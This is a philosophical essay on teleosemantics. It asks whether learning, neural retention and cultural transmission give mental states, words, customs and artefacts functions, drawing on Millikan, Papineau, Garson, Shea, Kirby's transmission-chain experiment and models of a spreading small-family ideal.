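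The best candidate for selection in learning is the way a pigeon learns to peck a button for food. The pigeon pecks at various things in a box until it happens to peck the button and receives food, and then it pecks the button more and more often. Kingsbury allows that this may be selection, even though each peck comes from a lasting state of the pigeon's brain and not from the peck before it. The reason is that a mother's heart doesn't directly make her daughter's heart either, and hearts are the standard example of things with functions.

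A gardener's trial and error is harder to classify. She plants two varieties of tomato and drops the one that does worse. She then tries more and less acid soil, finds that more acid is better, and finally gets good tomatoes by adding nutrients as well. Each hypothesis seems to descend from an earlier one that partly succeeded. But she stops changing the hypothesis she ends up believing, so it survives without leaving descendants. Kingsbury considers instead counting each year's planting as a copy of the last, and concludes that such learning might sometimes be selection if we describe it carefully enough.

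Her strongest example is the belief that Paris is the capital of France. She read it in a book, without first entertaining the idea that London was the capital and discarding it because it led to failure. People learn a great deal this way, and much of it brings them no reward.

Kingsbury denies that the belief could get its function from its concepts, even if selection produced them. If a blade, a cog and a handle from other devices came together by accident, the result might open cans, but opening cans wouldn't be its function. She allows that a belief might get its *content* from its concepts without having a function of its own. Papineau needs roughly this for new desires. But it requires selection to have given the concepts their contents, and infants form many concepts before they can do much that anyone could reward.

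### Can persistence do the work of copying?

Garson and Papineau accept that synapses don't reproduce. Even if a synapse helps its neuron grow more synapses, those aren't copies of it, just as a second child isn't a copy of the first even if the first made the parents want another. But Garson and Papineau think it's arbitrary to require copying. On their view, a trait can also get a function because one of its effects made it *last longer* than its rivals in a population. This removes the oddity in the tomato case, since the final hypothesis only has to outlast the others, but it doesn't help with the Paris case, where there were no rivals.

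It also seems to give the rocks a function. Garson and Papineau's main reply is that scattered rocks don't form a population, because how fast one wears away makes no difference to the others. They also point out that selection among neurons can be cumulative, with one round building on the last, but they hesitate to make this a requirement for having a function. Dark peppered moths went from a small fraction of the moths in Manchester in the 1840s to over 90 per cent in the 1890s, and many people would say that their colour had the function of camouflage even though the change was simple.

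Neander saw that the reply about populations fails if the rocks are in a pile, where hard ones grind down soft ones. Garson first answered that each rock in a pile affects only its neighbours, whereas most members of a population affect one another. But Roloff (2023) points out in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* that in a pile of three, every rock can affect every other. Brandon Conley suggested shaking the rocks in a container, where they would all collide.

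In 2024 Garson conceded that the rocks met his earlier condition for being a population, and proposed a new one. Members of a population must be of the same type and must affect one another's prospects *by using common resources*, so that what one uses changes what is available to the rest. Two mice racing for the same pellet meet this condition, but rocks that merely grind against each other don't, because they aren't using anything up.

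The new condition excludes all of these rocks, but it may not exclude every rock. Suppose a sheltered crevice on the beach has room for only a few rocks. Flat rocks slide in, keep the others out and so last longer. They seem to meet Garson's condition, which would give their flatness the function of getting them into the crevice. Garson could deny that a rock "uses" a crevice, but he would then have to explain what using something involves.

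Requiring competition also risks excluding too much. In the rat example, the blue synapse disappears because it never leads to food, and it might have disappeared even without the red one. The two form a population only if they also compete for something, such as space on the third neuron or substances it supplies. Real synapses may well compete in this way, but then whether the rat's synapse has a function depends on a detail that seemed irrelevant to the original explanation.

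The requirement that members be of the same type also causes problems. Birds and crabs may compete for the same prey, and *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* argues that Garson can exclude such cases only arbitrarily. The paper instead restricts functions to "selection for service". If this means that an item must last because it serves something beyond itself, it would distinguish a synapse that helps a rat get food from a rock that merely lasts. It would also fit the judgement that the fruit fly's segregation distorter, which spreads without helping the fly, has no function in doing so.

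The copying account faces similar problems. Clay crystals may be able to grow, break apart and pass on their structure, so that some kinds spread and displace others. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that duplicates ball bearings when they fall into certain gaps, which smooth ones do more often. Both cases involve copies and lineages, but most people would deny that the crystals or ball bearings have functions. The rocks are therefore a reason to add something to the persistence account, but not a decisive reason to prefer the copying account.

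Roloff has a different reason for treating persistence as at most a marginal source of functions. Copying can make a trait spread, but persistence alone can only remove the trait's rivals. Persistence also keeps a whole individual with nearly all its properties, so it explains why this synapse still exists, not why synapses of its type became common. This difference is real, but it may not matter much for content. To have a function that it can fail to perform, the rat's synapse needs a past effect that explains why it still exists, and it has one even if no other synapse is like it.

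The dispute leaves two tests for whether a process gives its products functions directly:

- **Copying with lineages.** Later items are copies or descendants of earlier ones, and they exist partly because an effect of the earlier items led to more copying than their rivals achieved.
- **Differential retention.** An item remains, while rivals in the same population disappear, because of an effect that it had.

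Natural selection passes the copying test, and the pigeon's learning arguably does. The rat's synapse passes only the retention test, and only if it and its rival form a population. The belief about Paris passes neither, so on Millikan's theory its function has to come from mechanisms that do. Words and customs are obvious candidates for passing the copying test. It is less clear whether either test applies to gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly making small changes to its numerical settings.

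## How does cultural selection give words, customs and ideas their functions?

People call dogs "dogs" because earlier speakers did, and carpenters' hammers look much like the hammers of a century ago because toolmakers keep copying the design. Millikan meant her theory to cover such things from the start. Millikan applies one definition of "proper function" to organs, instincts, customs, words and artefacts alike. Origgi and Sperber (2000), in *Evolution, communication and the proper function of language*, quote the part of it that deals with functions an item has directly, rather than deriving them from the mechanism that made it. An item has the direct proper function F if:

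1. it originated as a reproduction of earlier items;
2. those earlier items performed F, partly because of the properties that the reproduction preserved; and
3. the item exists because they performed F.

The definition doesn't mention genes. Hearts satisfy it because earlier hearts pumped, and hammers satisfy it because earlier hammers drove nails well, which is why people keep making them. A hammer used only to hold down papers still has the function of driving nails.

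### The function of an order

Few people ever repeat a whole sentence they have heard. But as Millikan points out, they do copy words and grammatical patterns, such as the imperative in "Shut the door".

English speakers keep using the imperative because hearers have often enough complied. Hearers keep complying because they have often enough benefited, as when a child who is told to hold on tight does so and avoids a fall. If hearers stopped complying, speakers would have no reason to use the form, and hearers would stop if complying never benefited them.

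Someone who says "Shut the door" reproduces a pattern from earlier speech. Earlier uses of the pattern got hearers to act, partly because hearers recognised its form, and the pattern is still in use because it had this effect. So, by the definition, its function is to get hearers to do what the sentence describes.

On Millikan's view, ordinary statements have the function of producing *true* beliefs in hearers, not just beliefs, because hearers have to gain something too. Nobody could learn to understand a language if too many of the sentences they heard in it were false. A false statement therefore fails to perform its function, much as a diseased heart does.

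"Often enough" can mean much less often than "usually", as with the alarm calls of Papineau's jumpy vervet monkeys. *Millikan, meaning and minimalism* notes that on Millikan's account a convention can persist even though speakers often use it for irregular purposes and hearers often don't believe what they are told or do as they are told.

What a sentence is for can therefore differ from what a speaker wants from it. If a man lies to his brother that the bank is shut, to keep him away from it, he intends to produce a false belief. The sentence still has the function of producing a true one, and the lie works only because his brother is used to statements that do so. Millikan says that a speaker's intention can give a particular utterance a further function, which may conflict with the public one. On this view, a language model's words also inherit public functions from human speech, whether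 or not the model has purposes of its own.

Selection keeps a word in use because of its effect on hearers, even though chance may explain why a language ended up with that word and not another. "Dog" is intrinsically no better than the German "Hund" for talking about dogs, and Millikan says in the abstract of *Language Conventions Made Simple* that conventions spread partly because of precedent, not because they are intrinsically better at performing some function. Precedent matters because it changes what a word can do. In London, "dog" makes people think of dogs and "Hund" mostly doesn't, so English speakers go on using "dog".

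### Direct or derived?

Origgi and Sperber accept Millikan's definition but ask how a word's cultural history fits with the biology of the people who learn it. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, they assume that people have an evolved capacity for acquiring language.

Someone who knows English has an entry for the word "now" in memory. On their account, the entry has a direct cultural function, because generations of people have learned the word as a result of what it does in conversation. It also has a derived biological function, because the capacity for language has the function of producing entries that suit the community the learner grows up in.

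They compare this with a gosling, George, whose brain forms an image of his mother Samantha soon after he hatches. The image has the derived biological function of helping George to follow Samantha. It has no cultural function, because George didn't get it from other geese that had found it useful. The entry for "now" has a history of both biological and cultural selection.

Words have their functions both directly and by derivation, and the two don't conflict. The biological function is very general, something like fitting the speaker to the local language, so it is the cultural function that distinguishes "now" from "then". We can therefore learn more about what a particular word is for from its history than from the evolution of the brain.

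### Obeying and understanding

Origgi and Sperber disagree with Millikan about which effect of a word is its function. In their example, Julia puts a piece of cheesecake in front of Henry and says "Eat!" On Millikan's view, the imperative has performed its function if Henry eats. But Julia may be ordering him to eat, encouraging him, or giving him permission because he is too polite to start. If Henry realises that she is encouraging him, he has understood her, even if he leaves the cake on the plate. If he instead eats one crumb, or freezes the cake and eats it a month later, he has complied with the literal meaning of "Eat!" but misunderstood her.

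Millikan answers that many traditional patterns look alike, and that the hearer identifies which of them the speaker is reproducing. Origgi and Sperber object that she doesn't explain how hearers do this. They also deny that a word has a short list of meanings to choose from. The "now" in "I feel great now" can cover a minute or several years. Someone who turns down dinner by saying "I have eaten" means that she has eaten enough not to want more, and she would mislead her hosts if she had eaten only one peanut.

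They propose instead that a word's function is to give the hearer *evidence* of what the speaker means. The imperative indicates only that the speaker is presenting something as desirable in some way, and the hearer works out the rest from the situation. One of their reasons is that speakers can get hearers to understand them much more reliably than to obey them, so understanding is more likely to keep a word in use. Another is that hearers who automatically believed what they heard would resemble people under hypnosis, and liars could easily exploit them. *Conventions and belief-desire psychology* makes the related criticism that Millikan underestimates how much the interests of speakers and hearers diverge.

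The appeal to reliability is weaker than it looks, because something can have a function it rarely performs, as sperm do. If people understood orders but never acted on them, there would be little point in giving any. So both understanding and compliance seem to help explain why the imperative has survived. Understanding leads to compliance, as the antelopes' oxygen uptake led to richer pasture. But Neander's test for such cases favours Origgi and Sperber, because if Henry understands Julia but refuses the cake, nothing has gone wrong with the word "eat".

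The choice also affects how much cultural selection can explain. If words work by revealing what speakers intend, they depend on intentions that already have content. The history of "dog" could then explain why English speakers use that sound for dogs, but not how anyone came to think about dogs. Millikan's account doesn't require speakers to think about anyone's mind, but it still assumes that hearers can form beliefs.

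### Did anyone find out, or did selection do it?

Customs raise a different problem, because some seem suited to facts that nobody knows. *Two Modes of Transgenerational Information Transmission* (Shea, 2014) distinguishes two ways in which one generation can pass useful information to the next.

Shea calls information *detection-based* when a parent detects something and passes on a sign of it. The American bellflower, for example, does well as an annual if it grows in a sunny gap in the woods, but as a biennial if it grows in shade. Its seeds start on one course or the other before they can easily detect the light around them. Experiments found that the course depends on where the mother plant grew, which is a good guide because most seeds fall nearby.

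In the second, which produces *selection-based* information, no individual detects anything. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* (Shea, 2012) gives the example of a Caribbean hummingbird whose females develop long, curved bills that fit the flowers they feed from. A young female's bill grows this way even if she has never met such a flower. Birds with better-fitting bills left more descendants, so the genes for such bills became a sign of what the local flowers are like.

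We usually assume human culture works in the first way, with someone discovering a useful trick and teaching it to others. Shea argues that it could also work in the second way. Suppose some families soak a certain root overnight before cooking it and others don't, and that soaking removes a poison whose effects take years to appear. Nobody connects the illness with the cooking. If children cook as their parents did, families that soak the root will leave more descendants, and soaking will become more common. The custom would then carry the information that the root is poisonous, although no one ever discovered this.

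On Shea's theory, the custom might *represent* this, with a content like "this root is poisonous, so soak it". But it does so only if the way customs pass from parents to children itself has the function of handing down whatever selection has favoured. A correlation that selection happened to build up isn't enough. DNA seems to have such a function, because evolution has refined it as a means of inheritance, but it is less clear that anything in human culture does.

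The two possibilities give the soaking different kinds of function. If a cook noticed that people who ate soaked roots stayed healthy, she had a purpose in soaking them, and the custom may have spread along with her purpose. If nobody noticed, then only the history of copying can give the soaking the function of removing poison. In that case, the soaking spreads because the people who do it have more children, whereas a word can spread among people who have none.

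Many real customs probably depend on both copying and individual testing. Shea mentions a tournament between strategies for social learning, in which the most successful strategies tried out behaviours they had observed and kept only those that worked. Such learners benefit from earlier people's discoveries as well as from their own trials.

### Copying the useless steps

For customs to build up information in the second way, people have to copy them even when they can't see the point. There is some evidence that children do. In experiments, children and chimpanzees watch an adult get a reward out of a puzzle box by a series of actions, some of them useless. When the box is opaque, both copy the whole series. When it is transparent, so that they can see which actions do nothing, chimpanzees skip the useless ones, but children tend to copy them anyway.

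Psychologists call this *over-imitation*. It seems to increase with age. Infants of 12 to 18 months mostly try to achieve the outcome, five-year-olds copy obviously useless steps in many situations, and adults do so even more. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that studies have confirmed it in several cultures and found no evidence of it in other primates.

It is odd that the more intelligent species over-imitates, but Shea suggests that this may be an adaptation for passing on behaviour accurately, including behaviour whose benefits no individual could detect. For example, a child who left out every step that seemed pointless would also leave out the soaking, even though it is beneficial.

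Children may copy unnecessary steps for other reasons. Five-year-olds can tell which steps seem unnecessary, but they appear to think these steps have a purpose they don't know about, which is often a reasonable guess when an adult does something deliberately. Results are also mixed on how reliably children pass useless steps on to other children, and a custom has to survive many such handovers. These studies didn't test chains of parents and children, where Shea's proposal most needs accurate copying. Shea concludes that the question is still open. *The functions of imitative behaviour in humans* similarly separates the function of passing on particular behaviours from the "meta-function" of making transmission reliable in general. Over-imitation shows that people can pass on customs without seeing their point, but not that it evolved for this purpose.

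### An alien language

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, watched a small artificial language change as people learned it from one another. They told university students that they would be learning an "alien" language, which had labels for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle, in black, blue or red, that moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. At the start, each picture had a computer-generated label of two to four random syllables, so the labels had no system.

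The first student in each chain studied 14 of the pictures with their labels, in three rounds. She then had to type the alien's label for all 27, including the 13 she hadn't studied. Her answers became the language for the next student, who studied a new random selection of them, and so on for ten generations. The students didn't know that they were learning another student's answers or that their own would go to anyone else. They were just trying to reproduce the language correctly, and many didn't notice that the test included new pictures.

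Kirby and colleagues ran four chains of ten students in this way, then four more with a filter. Whenever the previous student had used the same label for several pictures, the researchers kept only one of those pictures, chosen at random, in the next student's training. An ambiguous label therefore couldn't spread by covering more and more pictures. The students didn't know about the filter.

They measured error by how much each student's labels differed from the previous student's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). They measured structure by whether similar pictures had similar labels, compared with 1,000 random reshufflings of the same labels.

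| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Different labels at the start | 27 | 27 |
| Different labels after ten generations, by chain | 2, 4, 5, 4 | 16, 12, 12, 23 |
| Average fall in error | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Average rise in structure, in standard deviations | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Typical result | One label for a whole class of pictures | Labels built from meaningful parts |

In one of the unfiltered chains, students were using *tuge* for everything that moved horizontally by the fourth generation. By the eighth, they also used *poi* for everything that spiralled, and had separate labels for bouncing squares, circles and triangles. A student could learn this system from half the pictures and label the rest correctly, and in some chains the last students reproduced the previous language perfectly after studying only about half of it.

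With the filter, a different kind of system appeared. By the ninth generation of one chain, every label except *renana*, for a bouncing red circle, had a part for the colour, a part for the shape and a part for the movement. Kirby and colleagues argue that the students weren't simply imposing the structure of their own language, since similar students produced very different systems in the two experiments.

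The experiment is good evidence that repeated learning can change what a signal stands for without anyone intending it. Nobody decided that *tuge* should mean horizontal movement. Labels that fitted a pattern survived because the next student could work them out, while others tended to disappear.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that cultural selection gives signals *functions* of Millikan's kind. None of the students used a label to tell anyone anything, so no speaker or hearer benefited from what a label did. The labels survived because people could learn them. One chain ended with two labels for 27 pictures, which would make a very poor language, and Kirby and colleagues say that the languages needn't become better for communication. The filter stands in for the need to be understood, but the experimenters imposed it.

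The students also knew from the start that the labels stood for pictures, and they could already think about colour, shape and movement. One of them said afterwards that "color is not important to these aliens". The experiment shows how transmission can change which signals are paired with meanings people already grasp, but not how a sound could come to mean something to creatures that had no contents to pair it with.

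### Copying or rebuilding?

The students in Kirby's experiment studied part of a language and rebuilt the rest, so they did not copy very much. Sperber thinks cultural transmission generally works this way. This could be a problem for Millikan, because her definition requires present items to be reproductions of earlier ones.

Origgi and Sperber point out that children hear quite different sets of sentences and yet end up with similar grammars. Children also learn a word's meaning from different situations, and in many of these the speaker is using the word loosely, so Origgi and Sperber ask what there is to copy "on the semantic side". Their explanation is that similar minds draw similar conclusions from different evidence. In *Imitation explains the propagation, not the stability of animal culture*, Claidière and Sperber (2009) use a review of transmission-chain experiments and a formal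 model to argue similarly that imitation may spread a behaviour through a group of animals but isn't accurate enough to keep it the same for generations.

If so, a custom or word might last because it suits the way people think, not because of anything earlier instances achieved. It would then fail the third part of Millikan's definition.

Moore (2013) argues that children could learn linguistic conventions by imitation after all, because earlier accounts exaggerated how much someone must know to follow a convention. But Millikan's theory may not need imitation. Origgi and Sperber themselves keep her definition, and suggest that "reproduction" can mean producing the same type of thing repeatedly, as a mould does, without copying one instance from another.

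The mould comparison understates the role of earlier items. A dent in one jelly doesn't affect a second one from the same mould, so the second isn't a reproduction of the first in Millikan's own sense, which requires that the later item would have been different if the earlier one had been. Words meet this requirement. A child in Lyon learns "chien" rather than "dog" because the people around her say "chien", however much she has to work out for herself. If their usage had been different, hers would have been too.

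If a feature of a language depends on what earlier speakers said, their successes can help explain it, and it can have a cultural function. If children would have come up with the same feature whatever they heard, their minds explain it, and any function it has is more likely to be biological. Sperber's objection therefore limits how much of language has cultural functions, but it doesn't show that words have none.

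### Hammers have no offspring

In *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective*, Beth Preston objects to carrying ideas over from biology to artefacts at all. She agrees that biological traits and artefacts both have proper functions, but argues that "selection" does not identify these functions correctly and that "fitness" has no counterpart in culture. She recommends studying how people reproduce and use things instead.

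Fitness is hard to apply to artifacts. A biologist can count a frog's offspring, but it is unclear which hammer is the parent of a new one, because the toolmaker may have worked from a drawing, from ten earlier models or from memory.

Nanay, in *Cultural Replication and Microbial Evolution*, replies that biology has the same difficulty. Bacteria can pass genes to bacteria that aren't their offspring, so it is hard to describe their evolution by comparing parents with offspring. He therefore prefers to describe selection much as Kingsbury does, as repeated cycles of copying and interaction with the surroundings. He adds that a single property can be copied, rather than a whole object. We can then ask why toolmakers keep reproducing the shape of a hammer's head without having to find the hammer's parent.

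This seems a good answer on fitness. Millikan's definition doesn't mention fitness either, only reproduction and past performance, so Preston's recommendation is closer to it than her criticisms suggest. Preston's doubts about selection are harder to answer. A manufacturer may keep stamping a maker's mark on its hammers because the hammers sell well, but they sell well because of their heads. As with selection *for* warm coats and selection *of* heavy ones, there is selection for the heads and only selection of the mark. But this distinction may be hard to apply when people reproduce something partly out of habit, partly for its looks and partly because it works.

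### When somebody meant it

People also design things on purpose. *Design Without Designer?* contrasts hearts, whose function comes from past selection, with vaccines, which scientists develop to prevent disease. Defenders of cultural evolution often reply that a Darwinian account can include intentions as one of the causes of what people copy. The paper argues that this reply doesn't resolve the tension, and that accepting it could mean giving up Darwin's main achievement, explaining design without a designer. It proposes that selection and purpose belong to different levels of explanation.

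In *Artifacts and Their Functions*, Eaton defends an account like Millikan's against the view that a maker's intentions settle what an artefact is for. The two views often agree. Scientists meant vaccines to prevent disease, and doctors keep ordering them because they do. But suppose a chemist invents a drink to cure headaches. It does nothing for headaches, but people keep buying it for a century because they like the taste. The chemist's intention gave the first bottle its function, if anything did, but it is much less plausible that this intention makes all of today's bottles failed medicines.

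The first vaccine is a harder case for Eaton's side. It had no predecessors whose success could explain why it existed, yet its function was surely to prevent disease. Millikan can say that this function was derived from its makers' intentions, but those intentions, like the trackpad designer's, already had content. Even for later vaccines, past success leads to more copying mainly because people *believe* that vaccines work.

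Words depend less on such beliefs, because speakers can keep using a word that works without any view about why it works. The students who gave *tuge* its meaning, for example, didn't know they were changing anything.

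## Can culture detach the content of a state from biological fitness?

A priest who takes a vow of celibacy has learned from other people to value a way of life that leaves him without descendants. Ramsey and De Block, in *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*, mention celibacy as one of many human practices that are biological dead ends. If such a value can last because people keep teaching it to one another, perhaps cultural selection can also determine what people's thoughts are about, regardless of how those thoughts affect people's biological fitness (expected success in leaving descendants).

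The idea that culture detaches content from fitness combines three claims, each of which needs its own argument:

- *The spread claim.* A cultural variant can become common while lowering the biological fitness of the people who adopt it. (A cultural variant is one of several competing things that people learn from each other, such as two words for dogs or two opinions about how many children to have. Dawkins and Millikan call it a meme.)
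- *The content claim.* What the resulting state is about depends on what explains why people copied the variant, and not on any benefit to their genes.
- *The independence claim.* The content of the state no longer depends on Darwinian selection at all.

### A small-family ideal

A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates the claim about spread. Suppose people who hold the ideal of a small family have 0.8 times as many children as everyone else, and their children inherit the ideal. Each person in the new generation who hasn't inherited it then meets one other person at random. If the person they meet holds the ideal, they adopt it with probability c. Nobody gives it up.

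While the ideal is rare, nearly everyone a holder meets is a non-holder, so each holder makes about c converts. The ideal's share of the population is therefore multiplied by about

0.8(1 + c)

in each generation, and it grows if this number is greater than 1, which requires c to be more than 0.25.

If c is 0.3 and 10 per cent of people hold the ideal, their smaller families reduce its share to about 8.2 per cent, and conversions then raise it to 10.4 per cent. The ideal keeps spreading until everyone holds it, and people then have 0.8 times as many children as non-holders had at the start. If c is 0.2, the ideal dies out if it starts rare.

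This shows that the spread claim is coherent, but the process is very slow. With c at 0.3, the ideal takes about forty generations, or roughly a thousand years, to spread from 10 per cent of the population to half. Real declines in fertility have been much faster, so people must influence each other more than this.

Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits*, built more realistic models to explain why fertility usually falls after death rates do. In the simplest one, fast reproducers have a birth rate f and slow reproducers a lower birth rate s. Both die at the rate d. People switch in both directions, but more of them switch to slow reproduction, and b measures the difference. Crowding limits the size of the population. Slow reproduction takes over completely if

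d < s / (1 + (f − s)/b)

For example, let f be 0.05 a year, s 0.04 and b 0.01. Slow reproduction then takes over if people live more than 50 years on average, and disappears if they live less than 40. Between these values, both kinds of people remain. Lifespan matters because births in a crowded population mostly fill places left by deaths. When people live longer, fewer places become free, so having more children makes less difference, while persuasion continues as before.

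Wodarz and colleagues also simulated people on a grid who copy their neighbours. Slow reproducers again had 0.8 times the birth rate of fast ones, but were slightly more influential, because people overlooked 7 per cent of their fast-reproducing neighbours when considering whether to switch. Fast reproduction won when the death rate was 0.001 per step, and slow reproduction won when it was 0.0001. In a version where the population could keep growing, fertility fell substantially within one to three generations.

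The effect of mortality depends on the assumption that slow reproducers have more influence. The argument for this assumption is that people with fewer children can put more into wealth and status, which makes others want to imitate them. This is plausible, but the simulations don't test it.

### What happened to real families

In England and Wales, women had nearly five children each on average in the 1870s and about two by the 1930s. Fertility in Western Europe fell below replacement level, about 2.1 children per woman, in the 1970s and 1980s. Wodarz and colleagues report that people's stated ideal family size in German-speaking countries has also fallen, to an average of about 1.7 children. According to Pike, over half of the world's population lives in countries with below-replacement fertility.

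These figures don't show that people copied a small-family ideal, since they might all have responded separately to the cost of raising children. Better evidence comes from 1877, when a London court tried Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant for publishing a pamphlet on birth control. Newspapers covered the trial across the British Empire. Public Discourse (2019) describes research that found that fertility then fell sharply among English-speaking settlers in Canada, compared with their French-speaking neighbours, and among those in South Africa, compared with the Boers. It also fell more sharply among recent British immigrants to the United States than in the rest of the country.

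Neighbours presumably faced fairly similar economic conditions, so the differences suggest that something spread through English-language news. We can't tell from them whether it was an ideal, practical information about contraception, or the feeling that using contraception was now respectable. The groups also differed in religion, which may have affected how they reacted.

Even if small families did spread by imitation, they would support the spread claim only if they lowered fitness. Pike describes an older explanation on which they don't, because parents with fewer children can invest more in each and may end up with more successful offspring. Anna Goodman and colleagues (2012) tested this by following about 14,000 people born in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929, together with their descendants. Descendants of people with small families did better at school and earned more, but they didn't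 have enough extra children to make up for the smaller number at the start. So small families did lower fitness, at least in this population.

The effect may not last, because people who resist the ideal leave more descendants. The Amish, who keep apart from much of the surrounding culture, had 7.7 children per woman, according to Lawrence Greksa in 2002. If some people are less easily persuaded for partly genetic reasons, natural selection will favour them, and c will fall. In the first model, non-holders can spread again through a population of holders once c is below 0.2. But the spread claim only requires the ideal to become common for a time despite its cost, and the evidence on family size makes it likely that this has happened.

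### Whose descendants count?

Whether *selection* spread the ideal is a further question, which matters because teleosemantics gets functions from selection. George Price published an equation in 1970 that splits the change in a trait from one generation to the next into two parts:

w̄Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is the trait, w is an ancestor's number of descendants, and a bar marks an average. The covariance is the part of the change due to selection, and measures whether ancestors with more of the trait have more descendants. The rest is due to *transmission*, and measures how far descendants differ, on average, from their own ancestors.

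Claire El Mouden, Daniel Nettle and their colleagues applied the equation to culture in 2014. In their version, a person's descendants are the people she influences, and her cultural fitness depends on how many people she influences and how strongly. (A variant can also have cultural fitness, which is its expected success in spreading to more people.) They showed that cultural selection favours cultural fitness, which can differ from genetic fitness.

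The first small-family model shows how different biological and cultural fitness can be. If we count biological children, selection lowers the ideal's share from 10 to 8.2 per cent, and transmission then raises it to 10.4 per cent because some people hold the ideal though their parents didn't. If we instead credit each convert to the holder who persuaded them, holders have an average cultural fitness of 1.04 and everyone else slightly less than 1. Selection then accounts for the whole increase from 10 to 10.4 per cent, although the same people hold the ideal under either count.

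Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, uses the equation to ask how culture affects biological fitness. The trait z is now the tendency to do whatever maximizes reproductive success. If people who do this also have more cultural influence, cultural selection will raise biological fitness. But if people have to choose between becoming prestigious and having children, as they may in many careers in industrial societies, cultural selection will lower it. Nettle thinks this could explain small families.

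But a trait can also change without selection. Nettle ran three simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, and songs became steadily simpler in each. In the first, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but tended to forget the surprising parts of songs. In the third, learners preferred singers with *complex* songs, but forgot so much that songs became simpler anyway. The three graphs look almost identical, so we can't tell from the trend alone whether selection caused it.

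The same could be true of families. Suppose people who grew up with three siblings remember how tired their parents were and decide to have three children, and those children later decide to have two. Small families would become normal even if no ideal had attracted more imitators than any other. In that case, cultural selection would not have given the small-family ideal a function, and the content claim would not apply to it. Nettle suspects that transmission generally does more than selection to shape culture. If he is right, the content claim applies to fewer ideas than we might expect from the amount of cultural change.

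### Is cultural fitness well defined?

Some critics think that cultural fitness makes no sense. Liane Gabora objects that culture has no generations, because an idea that seemed dead can come back into fashion. Ramsey and De Block reply that we can measure how common a variant is at two times, as biologists often do when generations overlap.

It is also unclear what to count when measuring cultural fitness. Suppose a designer draws a T-shirt, saves copies on her laptop and a flash drive, and has thousands of shirts made, of which she sells only 5 per cent. A few customers buy twenty each. If every copy counted, she could make her design fitter just by photocopying it. Ramsey and De Block instead count each person who adopts a variant once, just as botanists comparing white and purple foxgloves count plants rather than flowers. For the small-family ideal, this means counting the people who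 hold it, not the pamphlets in print.

Another difficulty is that people forget things and change their minds, so how common a variant becomes depends on how easily people pick it up, how long they keep it, and how many chances they have to learn it. In the first small-family model, nobody gives up the ideal. If 4 per cent of holders abandoned it in each generation, it would die out when rare, even with c at 0.3. Ramsey and De Block accept this and conclude that cultural fitness must include retention as well as copying.

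Pontus Strimling, Magnus Enquist and Kimmo Eriksson drew a stronger conclusion, because fitness can then fail to be transitive. A very funny joke that is hard to learn but hard to forget might coexist with either of two moderately funny jokes, which seems to make it exactly as fit as each of them. Yet if one of the moderately funny jokes is easier to learn, it will drive out the other. Ramsey and De Block answer that biology contains similar cases. Douglas firs might coexist with hemlocks in one forest and with spruces in another, even if spruces would drive out hemlocks. Fitness comparisons only hold between competitors in the same surroundings.

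These answers work well for counting variants, but Nettle raises a problem about the people who pass them on. Suppose a woman wants three children and her husband wants one, and after years of discussion they both want two. Each has influenced the other repeatedly, so neither is the other's cultural parent. In an earlier essay, *What is cultural evolution like?*, Nettle also argues that even where descent is clear, each person has indefinitely many cultural fitnesses, because she may influence people a great deal about games and hardly at all about science.

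This makes it hard to calculate a person's cultural fitness, but Millikan's definition of a function doesn't require this calculation. A variant can exist because of what earlier instances of it did even if nobody can say exactly who influenced whom.

### From being copied to being about something

Suppose cultural selection did spread the small-family ideal, and a woman who has picked it up wants no more than two children. If the content claim is right, her desire is about whatever explains why people copied the ideal.

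Taken literally, this can't be right. People may have copied the ideal because film stars held it, but her desire isn't about film stars. It isn't a desire to be imitated either, since having two children would satisfy it even if nobody ever followed her example. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, a set of lecture notes, raises a similar problem about astrology: what purpose could it have except to get itself reproduced, and why wouldn't that be the purpose of every meme?

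A cultural variant's function is some effect that led people to copy it, rather than the copying itself, just as a heart's function is to pump and not to produce more hearts. Which effect that is depends on how the variant spread.

If people noticed that families with fewer children were better off and imitated them for this reason, there was selection *for* having few children. But people may have imitated film stars in everything, so that the small-family ideal spread along with the stars' accents and hairstyles. Ramsey and De Block compare this kind of copying to genetic "hitchhiking", in which a gene spreads because of the organism's other genes. In that case there was only selection *of* the ideal, and having few children is not its function, just as being heavy is not the function of a polar bear's coat. Yet the woman wants the same thing either way, so the history of copying can't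 fix the content of her desire in every case.

Papineau's theory handles the first history well. Selection favoured the desire because it led people to have few children. Being better off is a later effect, so it does not count as the desire's specific function. For the second history, Papineau would have to say that the desire gets its content from its concepts, such as the concept of a child. The explanation of copying would then have to apply to those concepts, or to the simpler beliefs and desires that gave them their contents, rather than to the ideal.

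Millikan can treat both histories alike. In her view, the mechanisms that form people's desires have the function of producing states that bring about what they represent. So the woman's desire has the derived function of limiting her family to two, whatever made the ideal popular. This fits Millikan's claim that the functions of conscious purposes and intentions coincide with their contents. But her account needs a rule that links desires to what would satisfy them, and that rule has to come from the past success of many other desires. The popularity of the woman's desire adds at most a second function.

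Beliefs show more clearly that what makes a state useful can differ from what the state is about. Suppose parents tell their children that a spirit in the river drowns swimmers, and the belief survives because it keeps children out of dangerous currents. Acting on the belief is useful because the river is dangerous, but the children believe in a spirit that doesn't exist.

Millikan doesn't have to say that the children's belief is true. *Explanation in Biopsychology* (Millikan 1993) includes empty concepts among the common failures of our cognitive systems, and the concept of a river spirit seems to be empty. This describes the children better, but it relies on how concepts are supposed to work rather than on what kept the story going.

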